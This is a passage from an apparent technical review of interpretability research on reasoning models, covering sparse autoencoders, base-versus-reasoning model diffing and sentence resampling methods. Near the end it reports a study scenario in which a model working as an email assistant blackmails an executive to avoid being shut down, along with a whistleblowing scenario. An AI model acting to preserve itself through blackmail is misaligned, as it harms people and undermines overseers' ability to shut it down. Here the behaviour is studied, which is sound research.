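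The features are not very sparse. Yang and colleagues built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which is a reasoning model. On average, 29% of the features are active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version. That is roughly 260 and 320 features per step, compared with the three that Venhoff and colleagues allow.

Yang and colleagues tested the features by training small networks to predict a step's length, its first token and whether it is correct. They compared the results with those from token-level SAEs, using either the features at the step's last token or a combination of the features at all its tokens. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the first token, and a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Each cell gives the result for GSM8K, then for MATH-500.

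| Features used | Error in length (tokens) | First-token perplexity | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 / 33.3 | 61.0 / 75.0 | 70.5% / 70.7% |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 29.1 / 31.6 | 103.5 / 49.2 | 72.4% / 86.8% |
| Token-level SAE, all tokens | 25.8 / 30.3 | 61.6 / 18.6 | 74.4% / 86.9% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 2.1 / 1.9 | 4.1 / 1.5 | 78.6% / 82.7% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 2.0 / 1.6 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 80.6% / 86.2% |

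The results for length and first token are less striking than they look because the encoder has already read the whole step and is trained to pass on enough information to reproduce it, including how it starts and where it ends. The small networks are recovering information about a finished step, not forecasting one. An ordinary model isn't similarly trained to preserve the step's first word in the last token's activation, so the comparison favours the step-level SAE.

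The same problem affects the claim that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it. Predictions made from a finished step provide no evidence about what information the model had beforehand. On MATH-500, the token-level SAEs also predicted correctness at least as well as the step-level ones.

The sparse features outperformed the encoder activation from which they are computed. For the Qwen version on GSM8K, the error in length was 22.7 tokens with the activation and 2.1 with the features. The features can't contain more information than the activation that determines them, so their information must be in a form that a small network can use more easily.

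Yang and colleagues also tested whether the features leave out the earlier text. They encoded a step in one context, decoded it in another and asked language models to rate how much the result repeated the original context. The average scores were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5, where 5 means no overlap. But the models were also told to give incoherent text a high score if it didn't repeat the context. The test is therefore good evidence that the features carry little of the earlier text, but it doesn't measure whether they preserve the meaning of the step.

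They used the predicted correctness to weight a vote among 16 answers. This raised the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 86.7% to 90.0%, a gain of one problem, but did not change its scores on AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

The features inevitably depend somewhat on wording, because the decoder has to reproduce the step's exact words. A method that predicts a feature's activity from word patterns reached an F1 of 79% for the Qwen version on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the features have clear meanings, but a feature that only detects a phrase would also score well.

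The case studies are more encouraging. Changing features shared by several steps altered the phrasing, while swapping features specific to each step altered the order of operations or the strategy. There were too few cases to tell how often the features divide this way.

*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) moves even further from the model's internals. It trains SAEs on text embeddings (numerical summaries produced by a separate model) of passages up to 400 words long, then keeps the features that correlate most with correct answers. These features can help describe traces, but they cannot show how the reasoning model produced the traces.

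### Falsification tests for sentence-level features

Nobody seems to have published falsification tests like those in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for the features of these three SAEs. The tests would be fairly easy to run on Venhoff and colleagues' categories because there are so few. In the triangle example, a researcher could add "Wait, but" to the calculation, making it "Wait, but the area is 5 × 12 ÷ 2 = 30." If this moved the sentence from a calculation category to "reevaluation signals", the latter category would depend on wording. The opposite test would be to express a change of approach without the usual words, as in "The short sides meet at a right angle, so the height is unnecessary."

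The step-level SAE needs a different paraphrase test because some of its features must change with the wording for the decoder to reproduce the step. The test should check whether a consistent subset of features stays the same across paraphrases and changes when the operation changes. For RISE, a researcher could strengthen the reflection direction while preventing steps from starting with "Wait" or similar words, then count how often the model actually rechecks a result.

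## What reasoning training changes inside the model

A feature that researchers find in a reasoning model may already have existed in the base model. They can check with model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after a stage of training. Four studies have applied this method to reasoning training, and their results seem to conflict.

Galichin and colleagues searched the base model for the 46 features they had judged to represent reasoning, and found none. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues derived a direction from the base model's activations that makes the reasoning model backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues claim in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In *Transcoder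 Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a set of new features to approximate the change that training made to part of the network. Few of these features were obviously related to reasoning.

The studies differ in how the reasoning model was trained and in what they count as being present in the base model.

| Study | Reasoning model | What counts as present in the base model | Main result |
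|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Distilled | An SAE trained on its activations contains a similar direction | 0% to 4% of the 46 features |
| Ward and colleagues | Distilled | Its average activations give a direction that steers the reasoning model | One direction for backtracking |
| Venhoff and colleagues | RL-trained or distilled | It solves more problems when the right vector is added at the right time | About 76% of the accuracy gap recovered for RL-trained models, 11% for distilled ones |
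| Hu, Ward and colleagues | Distilled | Its own layers already do the computation, so nothing has to be added | 8.6% of the added features related to reasoning |

### Retraining an SAE in stages

Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of their distilled model, using ordinary text. They then continued its training with a different model, different text or both. Each extra stage used 30% as many tokens as training from scratch. They counted a feature as present if at least one direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with that feature.

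| Model | Text | Earlier extra stage | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | None | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | None | 4% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | None | 0% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | Base model, reasoning traces | 60% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | Reasoning model, ordinary text | 51% |

The researchers conclude that most of these features emerge only after reasoning training. But they also found none of the features in the reasoning model when it read ordinary text, even though they had discovered them in that model. Ordinary text may rarely involve the kind of reconsidering that these features respond to, in which case an SAE trained on it would not learn them. The base model's 0% on ordinary text could have the same cause.

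Comparing the two models on reasoning traces is fairer, and there the figures are 4% for the base model and 51% to 60% for the reasoning model. Longer SAE training on traces can't explain this difference, because the SAE that reached 51% had only one stage with traces, the same as the base model's SAE.

The threshold of 0.7 is very unlikely to produce matches by chance, because two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Missed matches are a much bigger concern. Even with the reasoning model and reasoning traces, the test missed 40% to 49% of the features. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to continuing an SAE's training instead of starting from scratch. Venhoff and colleagues cite an even lower match rate, about 30%, for large SAEs with different random seeds.

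A miss rate of about one half would not reduce 46 features to two, so the directions probably do differ between the models. Training may have created new directions or rotated old ones, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss a rotated feature. Suppose a feature's direction in the base model has a cosine similarity of 0.74 to its direction in the reasoning model, and the SAE's estimate of the base direction has a similarity of 0.9 to the true one. If the SAE's error is unrelated to the rotation, the measured similarity is 0.74 × 0.9, or about 0.67, and the test counts the feature as absent.

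Galichin and colleagues used randomly chosen features as a control when they compared layers, but not when they compared models, so we can't tell how much of the change between models is specific to reasoning.

### A direction that only the reasoning model uses for backtracking

The similarity of 0.74 in the example comes from Ward and colleagues, who studied the same two Llama models. The distilled model generated traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. The researchers ran both models on these traces, averaged each model's layer-10 activations from shortly before backtracking, and subtracted an overall average. The resulting vectors were most effective when the activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

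Adding either vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues infer that both models represent the same concept and that fine-tuning taught the distilled model to use it as a cue for backtracking.

The similarity of the two vectors is weak evidence for this by itself. Both models read identical text, and one began as a copy of the other, so averages for almost any property of the text would probably be similar. The steering result is stronger evidence, because the control vectors for other behaviours had much less effect.

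Ward and colleagues also tested whether the vector simply promotes words such as "wait". They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores. The base model's vector did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers sometimes did, but they steered less effectively. The first result rules out a direct effect on those words but not an indirect one, since the distilled model has 22 more layers through which the vector could raise the score of "wait".

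Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest setting in this comparison. The researchers themselves judged about 83% to be backtracking, and they noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labelled real backtracking as uncertainty. For the base model, the count could miss a change of approach expressed in other words.

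This direction is unlikely to be the whole mechanism behind backtracking. It is active across much of a trace, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction isn't active. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several cues, which would explain why steering needs at least a moderate strength. They describe their result mainly as proof that a base model can contain a representation relevant to reasoning.

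### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a base model can use such abilities to solve problems. In the 2026 version of their hybrid model, the base model writes the response while the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever their predictions differ, the software finds the most active category in the reasoning model's sentence-level SAE and adds the matching steering vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by a small network.

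In the triangle example, suppose the base model has just written that it will use 13 as the triangle's base and work out the height. It might continue with "The", while the reasoning model would write "Wait". If the SAE's most active category is reevaluation, the software adds that category's vector. The base model then has to identify the right angle by itself.

In one published example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered base model, Qwen2.5-32B, answers incorrectly. With steering, it makes an estimate, rejects it as too low, tries specific values and reaches the correct answer, 17.

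The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

$$\text{gap recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

Recovery is the share of the score gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes. If the base model scores 60%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 75%, the hybrid closes 15 of the 20 points, so recovery is 75%. Measured recovery is about 76% for RL-trained pairs, 11% for distilled pairs and 20% for QwQ-32B, whose training combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

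If the vectors only trigger abilities that the base model already has, high recovery means the reasoning model's advantage comes mostly from when it uses those abilities. That would make sense for reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own responses, but distillation could add knowledge or methods that the base model lacks. The result for QwQ suggests that fine-tuning matters even when reinforcement learning is also used, although QwQ is only one model.

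A low recovery is harder to interpret, because the base model may lack the ability or a few fixed vectors may be too crude to bring it out. For a different pair of base and distilled models, Hu, Ward and colleagues found that the two models' most likely next tokens differed at 39.2% of positions. With so many differences, a short list of vectors might not be enough even if the base model has most of the necessary skills.

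### How much the reasoning model contributes

The most serious objection to the hybrid is that it runs the reasoning model at every token. That model processes the problem and all the text so far, and may be able to solve the problem alone. A disagreement between the two models could mean that the base model is about to make a mistake, so the steering might provide more than general guidance on when to check.

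In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors cannot hold enough information to produce the right outputs for hundreds of problems. But the hybrid chooses among the vectors many times, and each choice can convey up to log₂ 15, or 3.9, bits. If the software steers 12% of the tokens in a 1,000-token response, the choices could convey up to about 470 bits, while a whole-number answer below 1,000 needs only 10. It seems unlikely that the categories encode answers, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out more subtle help.

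The hybrid has to consult the reasoning model to some extent, because the claim is that the reasoning model has learned the timing. A good test would be to have a small, weak reasoning model steer a much larger base model. If the hybrid were far more accurate than the small model, the extra ability would have to come from the base model.

The reasoning model had even more influence in the first version, where the software tried several steering strengths and used the reasoning model's probabilities to choose which of the resulting tokens to keep. That version reported these results on MATH500.

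| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The last two rows have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but its score differs by 4 points between them, which gives some idea of how much the measurements vary. This variation matters more when the gap to be recovered is small, as on GSM8K, where the distilled 32B model's 81.8% recovery was a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2.

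The first version took the 91% for QwQ as strong evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, and suggested that distillation may do the same. QwQ was its only model trained with reinforcement learning. With the revised method, QwQ recovers only about 20%, although the change in method means the two figures are not directly comparable. The best support now comes from models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The original claim covered both reinforcement learning and distillation, but the newer results support it only for reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on traces.

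Tests of the first version's components also suggest that timing was only part of the explanation. Besides the vectors for each category, Venhoff and colleagues had trained a general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text to capture common properties such as first-person writing. The table shows what each component added for QwQ on MATH500.

| Steering applied to the base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
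| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% |
| General vector and categories chosen by the SAE | 84.4% |

The general vector alone provided 13.4 of the 21 points gained, about two-thirds of the improvement, although it carries no information about which step should come next. It may have moved the base model into a style of writing in which it solves more problems. Choosing the right category at the right time added a substantial 6.6 points over choosing at random.

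### A sparse model of the change

Hu, Ward and colleagues modelled the difference between the two networks directly. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the distilled model built from it, concentrating on the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each token separately. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP, but a transcoder adapter $T$ learns only what fine-tuning changed:

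$$\text{MLP}_{reasoning}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x)$$

Each of the 28 layers has an adapter with 8,192 features, for about 229,000 in total. The combined model uses the original MLPs, the adapters and the distilled model's attention layers. Training pushes it to match the distilled model's activations and predictions while keeping the adapter features sparse. Another loss term passes activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other, so each adapter has to work with the real layers around it.

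The adapters approximate the distilled model well. The base model's top prediction differs from the distilled model's at 39.2% of tokens. Restoring only the distilled model's attention reduces this to 28.5%, while the adapters reduce it to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how sparse they are. The adapters also reproduce the distilled model's long responses and typically recover 50% to 90% of its accuracy gains.

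The model showed little sign of reasoning when it had the distilled model's attention but the original MLPs, so the changes to the MLPs are necessary. They may not be sufficient, because the adapters always ran with the distilled model's attention.

A language model classified 7,000 adapter features based on the passages that activated them. It labelled about 48% as general language features, 37% as concerning technical subjects and 8.6% as directly related to reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have more to do with knowledge of technical subjects than with mechanisms specific to reasoning. They call the count a rough measure. It doesn't account for how much each feature affects the answer, and a feature labelled as technical because it is active on algebra could well be part of how the model reasons about algebra.

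### The features behind "wait"

Hu, Ward and colleagues then traced one "Wait". The problem was to add up the bases $b$ greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model correctly found the bases 21 and 49 and wrote that their sum is 70, after which its most likely next word was "Wait".

In an attribution graph for that prediction, the largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. Those features depended partly on others active on the prompt's formatting, and otherwise mostly on information passed through the base model's own layers. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. Other graphs looked similar, including one in which a typo seemed to confuse the model.

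This "Wait" therefore looks more like a habit than a response to a suspected mistake. But the graph can't completely rule out such a response, because it doesn't show the base model's own computation as separate nodes. A check inside the original MLPs would not appear as a feature.

To test the explanation, the researchers selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond to the prompt's formatting. They either removed these features, which make up 2.4% of all adapter features, from the full adapter or added them to a model with no other adapter features.

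| Adapter features in use | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation features | 1.5 |
| All except hesitation and formatting features | 0.5 |
| None | Near 0 |
| Formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features | 8.2 |

The fall after removing features is unsurprising, because most of them were chosen for promoting hesitation words. It is more informative that the two groups together can produce frequent hesitation without any other adapter features, and that they have a much larger effect together than either has alone. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

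Removing both groups shortened responses by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH500, AMC23 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on the harder AIME 2025. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Much of this model's hesitation is therefore unnecessary on easier benchmarks, though some of it may help with difficult problems.

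The distilled Llama model did far worse on AIME 2024 when Galichin and colleagues banned ten reasoning words. This result and the one from removing features can both be right, because a ban blocks the words even where the reasoning depends on them, while removing the features still leaves an occasional "wait". The two experiments also used different models, word lists and problems.

### Using an SAE during fine-tuning

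In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to transfer reasoning from one model to another. They trained the SAE on one layer of a source model as it processed questions and answers with no reasoning in between. They then froze the SAE, inserted it into a target model and fine-tuned small additions to the target's weights so that the target's predictions with the SAE matched those without it. Finally, they removed the SAE.

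In one experiment, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was both source and target. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 48.1%, compared with 48.2% for a version trained with reinforcement learning and 39.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. Wang, Asilis and colleagues conclude that the necessary reasoning features were already latent in the "base model". But that model had already learned from R1's traces, so the result doesn't show what a model can do before any reasoning training.

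It is also unclear whether the SAE transfers reasoning features at all. The training rewards the target model for keeping its predictions stable despite the SAE's reconstruction errors, which might help even if no reasoning features are transferred. Inserting random errors of the same size would be a useful control.

The paper counted a feature as a reasoning feature if it was active at both markers around the thinking section and nowhere else in the prompt. Across 26 layers, the correlation between the number of these features and the final score is about −0.2, calculated from the paper's results, and the best-scoring layer had none. In the paper, three bell curves fitted to the counts have similar centres to three fitted to the scores. However, the scores range only from 45.5% to 49.4%, so curves fitted to them would be spread fairly evenly over the layers regardless of the features.

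### Which findings can hold together

The results for the distilled Llama model are compatible. Galichin and colleagues looked for close matches in an SAE's dictionary, while the direction that Ward and colleagues found is active across much of the text. A sparsity penalty makes an SAE less likely to learn a separate feature for such a direction, because the penalty grows each time the feature activates. The base model can therefore contain the direction even if its SAE has no matching feature. Fine-tuning seems to have added the link from this direction to backtracking.

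The adapter results support this account in another distilled model. The features that promote "wait" are new, but rely mainly on representations the base model already had. This evidence is not fully independent, because Jake Ward is an author of both studies. The recovery of only 11% for distilled models also fits the account, because steering the base model may not be enough to produce a behaviour if fine-tuning built a new link between a representation and that behaviour.

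The evidence favours the view that distilled models reason with representations already present in the base model, and that training adds new connections and probably some new knowledge. This view lies between two broader, incompatible claims. One is that the base model lacks the features behind this reasoning, and the other is that it has all the necessary skills and lacks only the knowledge of when to use them.

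The case that training mainly teaches timing is stronger for RL-trained models, but it rests on the hybrid experiments alone, since the other three studies used only distilled models. Qwen2.5-32B would be a good base model for a direct comparison, because the models built from it include an RL-trained model from the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, a distilled model and QwQ. Researchers could train adapters for all three and test whether reinforcement learning needs fewer new features than distillation to produce the same behaviour.

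## Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling the rest of the trace

Researchers can test whether a sentence matters without looking at activations. They remove the sentence, have the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times, and see how the final answers change. *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, does this for every sentence in a trace. An older test stops the model partway through and makes it answer immediately, so it can miss the effect of sentences that prepare for later work.

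### Forcing an early answer

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) truncated each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and prompted the model to answer from the truncated reasoning. They argue that if further sentences no longer change the answer, the model had already reached its conclusion and the remaining reasoning is post hoc.

Bogdan and colleagues tried a version of this on the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They interrupted it after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and collected 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after it. Sentences in which the model calculates something had the highest average importance.

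A forced answer, however, shows only what the model can answer at that point, not where its reasoning is heading. In the triangle example, suppose the model has just written that it will take 13 as the base and work out the height. It hasn't calculated the height yet, so a forced answer may well be wrong, even if the plan nearly always leads to the right area. The method would then attribute the correct answer entirely to the later calculation.

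The interruption may also change how the model works. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) uses an extreme form of the test, comparing the model's answer after a full chain of thought with its answer after none. The paper lists as a limitation that asking for only the answer may lead to different processing.

### Resampling from a token or a sentence

The alternative is to let the model finish its reasoning. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this for single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They hypothesized that replacing one token with another likely one can sometimes lead to a very different outcome. For example, in a story that begins with Billy waking up, "hotel" and "spaceship" lead to different plots. They expected most tokens to affect only surface features of the text.

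Bogdan and colleagues moved from tokens to sentences and from ordinary language models to reasoning models. A trace has far fewer sentences than tokens, so there are fewer points to resample from. For a sentence $S_i$, they compare two sets of 100 rollouts:

- In one set, the model continues from just before $S_i$ and writes some replacement $T_i$, followed by the rest of the trace and an answer $A'$.
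- In the other set, $S_i$ stays in place and the model continues from just after it to an answer $A$.

They then discard the rollouts in which the replacement means roughly the same as the original. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the remaining distributions of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\,\big]$$

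where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

Suppose $S_i$ is the sentence in which the model notices that the triangle has a right angle. With the sentence, 90% of rollouts answer 30 and 10% forget to halve the product and answer 60. Without it, the model has to find an awkward height, and suppose its answers split evenly between 30 and 60. The importance is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

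A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The score would be the same if the sentence had raised the share of wrong answers from 50% to 90%, because KL divergence doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A sentence with high importance may therefore have made the correct answer either more or less likely.

A stronger model might easily find the height, 60/13, and half of 13 × 60/13 is again 30. If nearly every rollout reached 30 by one route or the other, the sentence about the right angle would have an importance near zero, even though the calculation after it uses the right angle. Counterfactual importance measures whether the answers would differ without the sentence, not whether the model used it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully handle such overdetermination, in which several independent causes are each enough to produce the result.

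### The filter for meaning

The filter matters because a model often writes the same thing again. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements also mention the right angle, and 90% of their rollouts reach the answer 30. The other 40 replacements differ in meaning, and half of their rollouts reach 30. Overall, 74% of the rollouts reach 30, so the divergence from the original 90% is only 0.10. Keeping only the 40 different replacements raises the divergence to 0.51.

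In the example, the unfiltered measure underestimates the importance of a sentence that keeps coming back, whereas Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate the importance of such sentences. If replacements with the same meaning lead to the same answers, the unfiltered measure can only be too low, apart from sampling noise.

They compare meanings with a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector. A replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it is the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different no matter how much the sentences vary.

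An embedding model may also miss differences that matter in mathematics. It would probably rate "the height is 4.6" and "the height is 6.4" as very similar, since only the numbers differ. The filter would then discard the replacements most likely to change the answer, and calculations would look less important than they are. In the appendix, a smaller share of replacements count as different for calculations than for plans or expressions of doubt. This may be because the model has little choice about what to write in a calculation, but an insensitive filter would produce the same pattern.

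Strict filtering also leaves fewer rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. Even with ten, if the true rate of correct answers is 50%, getting three or seven correct would not be unusual. If 90% of answers in the other set are correct, seven correct answers give an importance of 0.15, while three give 1.03.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

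Bogdan and colleagues measured counterfactual importance on the 20 traces they had labelled, which came from ten MATH problems that the model solved only some of the time. They had found these by testing the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems. They left out the end of each trace, after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack had higher average counterfactual importance than those that recall facts or calculate. This reverses the top of the forced-answer ranking. Both results can hold if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. The calculations would then produce the answer, but the plan would already have largely determined it. Bogdan and colleagues call sentences with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace "thought anchors".

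The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar ranking on the same ten problems, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model. But with only ten problems, a few unusual traces could strongly influence the averages.

Position may also explain part of the ranking, because an early sentence has more of the trace left to influence. Sentences that set up the problem come near the start and scored fairly high. Sentences that check earlier work usually come in the second half and scored lower, and those that state the final answer scored lowest. Comparing plans and calculations at similar positions would help separate the effect of position from that of function.

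### The base-16 problem

One trace clearly shows the difference between the tests. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and the correct answer is 19. The obvious calculation counts four binary digits for each base-16 digit and gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model calculates 20 in sentence 8 and repeats it in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it decides to check, and mentions that a leading zero might affect the count. Sentence 13 is "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The model converts the number to 419,430, finds that it lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and gets 19 in sentence 41. It flags the conflict with 20, repeats its arithmetic and eventually attributes the difference to leading zeros.

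The share of rollouts with the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering misses this rise. Its accuracy at sentence 13 is zero because the model has only proposed the conversion and hasn't done it.

Accuracy was still low after the model wrote sentence 12, which contains the idea that solves the problem and which a person reading the trace might have picked as the most important sentence. Writing the idea down was evidently not enough to make the model follow it up.

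The paper lists five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the correct answer. One of those two also proposes converting the number to decimal, so it means nearly the same as the original and the filter should remove it. One of the unsuccessful replacements starts by writing the first 6 as 0110, which keeps the misleading zero.

### Links between sentences

The same rollouts show how sentences affect each other. Bogdan and colleagues calculate how much more often a later sentence $S_j$, or something similar to it, appears when $S_i$ stays in place:

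$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_j) = P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced})$$

In another problem, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It calculates 187 − 98 = 89. Stating this result raises the probability of several later rechecks by 0.16 to 0.28. The next sentence, where the model remarks that the difference seems large, raises their probability by 0.25 to 0.32.

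The rechecks did not help. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, so the answer should be 90. One recheck went back to the hundreds place, where the model's count was already right. The method can show that doubt leads to checking, but someone has to read the check to find out whether it helped.

These effects include indirect ones, since a plan may influence a conclusion only through the calculations between them. To look for more direct links, Bogdan and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each layer of the Qwen model has 40 attention heads, and each head distributes its attention over the earlier tokens differently.

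For every attention head, they calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. They measured this concentration with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. The heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so how much a head concentrates its attention is fairly stable across problems.

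Receiver heads attend most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and very little to calculations. Resampling gives similar results, except that checks had fairly low counterfactual importance. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, averaged 0.22. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces but is too weak for the score to identify important sentences reliably. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences share attention with more earlier ones.

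Switching heads off gives some evidence that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but the model's reasoning doesn't depend on any small group of them. On 32 problems, the model's accuracy was 64.1% with all its heads. Removing 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of the total, reduced it to 27.7%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. Accuracy was 48.8% after removing 256 receiver heads and 52.7% after removing 256 others. Removing 128 heads from either group made no significant difference.

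The third method, attention suppression, intervenes on a specific link between sentences. The researchers block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and run the model over the original trace. At each later token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. In the base-16 trace, this links the decision to check in sentence 12 to the statement in sentence 43 that the answer is now 19, and to the explanation about leading zeros in sentence 66.

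The link strengths had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. The correlation suggests that the methods measure something in common, but it is too weak to justify trusting an individual link just because one method finds it.

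*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises two further problems with suppression. First, the KL divergence measures any change in the predictions at a later sentence's position, even if the sentence the model wrote remains just as likely. Second, Bogdan and colleagues block only one sentence at a time. If a trace states a fact twice, blocking either statement may have little effect because the model can still read the other. The paper's method, AttriCoT, estimates how much each earlier unit contributed to the text the model wrote, and can use the results of removing several units together.

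### Handwritten replacements

In resampling, the model itself generates the replacement sentences. Earlier studies often used handwritten replacements, which are much easier to produce. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two methods give the same results in *Thought Branches*.

In one scenario, a model works as an email assistant and reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair. Some traces end with the model blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan, and measured how often the model still blackmailed him. They repeated the experiment with a scenario about whistleblowing.

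Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from a different trace by the same model. These three kinds had effects close to zero on average. For a fourth kind, the researchers had the model continue from the insertion point many times and selected a continuation with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing completely.

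In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites an inserted sentence that doesn't fit. A null result from a handwritten edit may therefore be weak evidence about whether sentences with that meaning matter.

However, the resampled sentences may work better than the handwritten ones because they are relevant to a particular claim, whether or not the model was likely to write them. A typical handwritten insertion is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One of the resampled sentences is "However, that's speculative", which responds directly to a far-fetched idea in the sentence before it. A further experiment supports this explanation. An agent with access to the model's token probabilities composed sentences for insertion, and these were still less effective than resampled ones.

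Macar and colleagues also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table gives the share of insertions the model ignored, then the share after which it changed its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
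| From another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| From another trace by the same model | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

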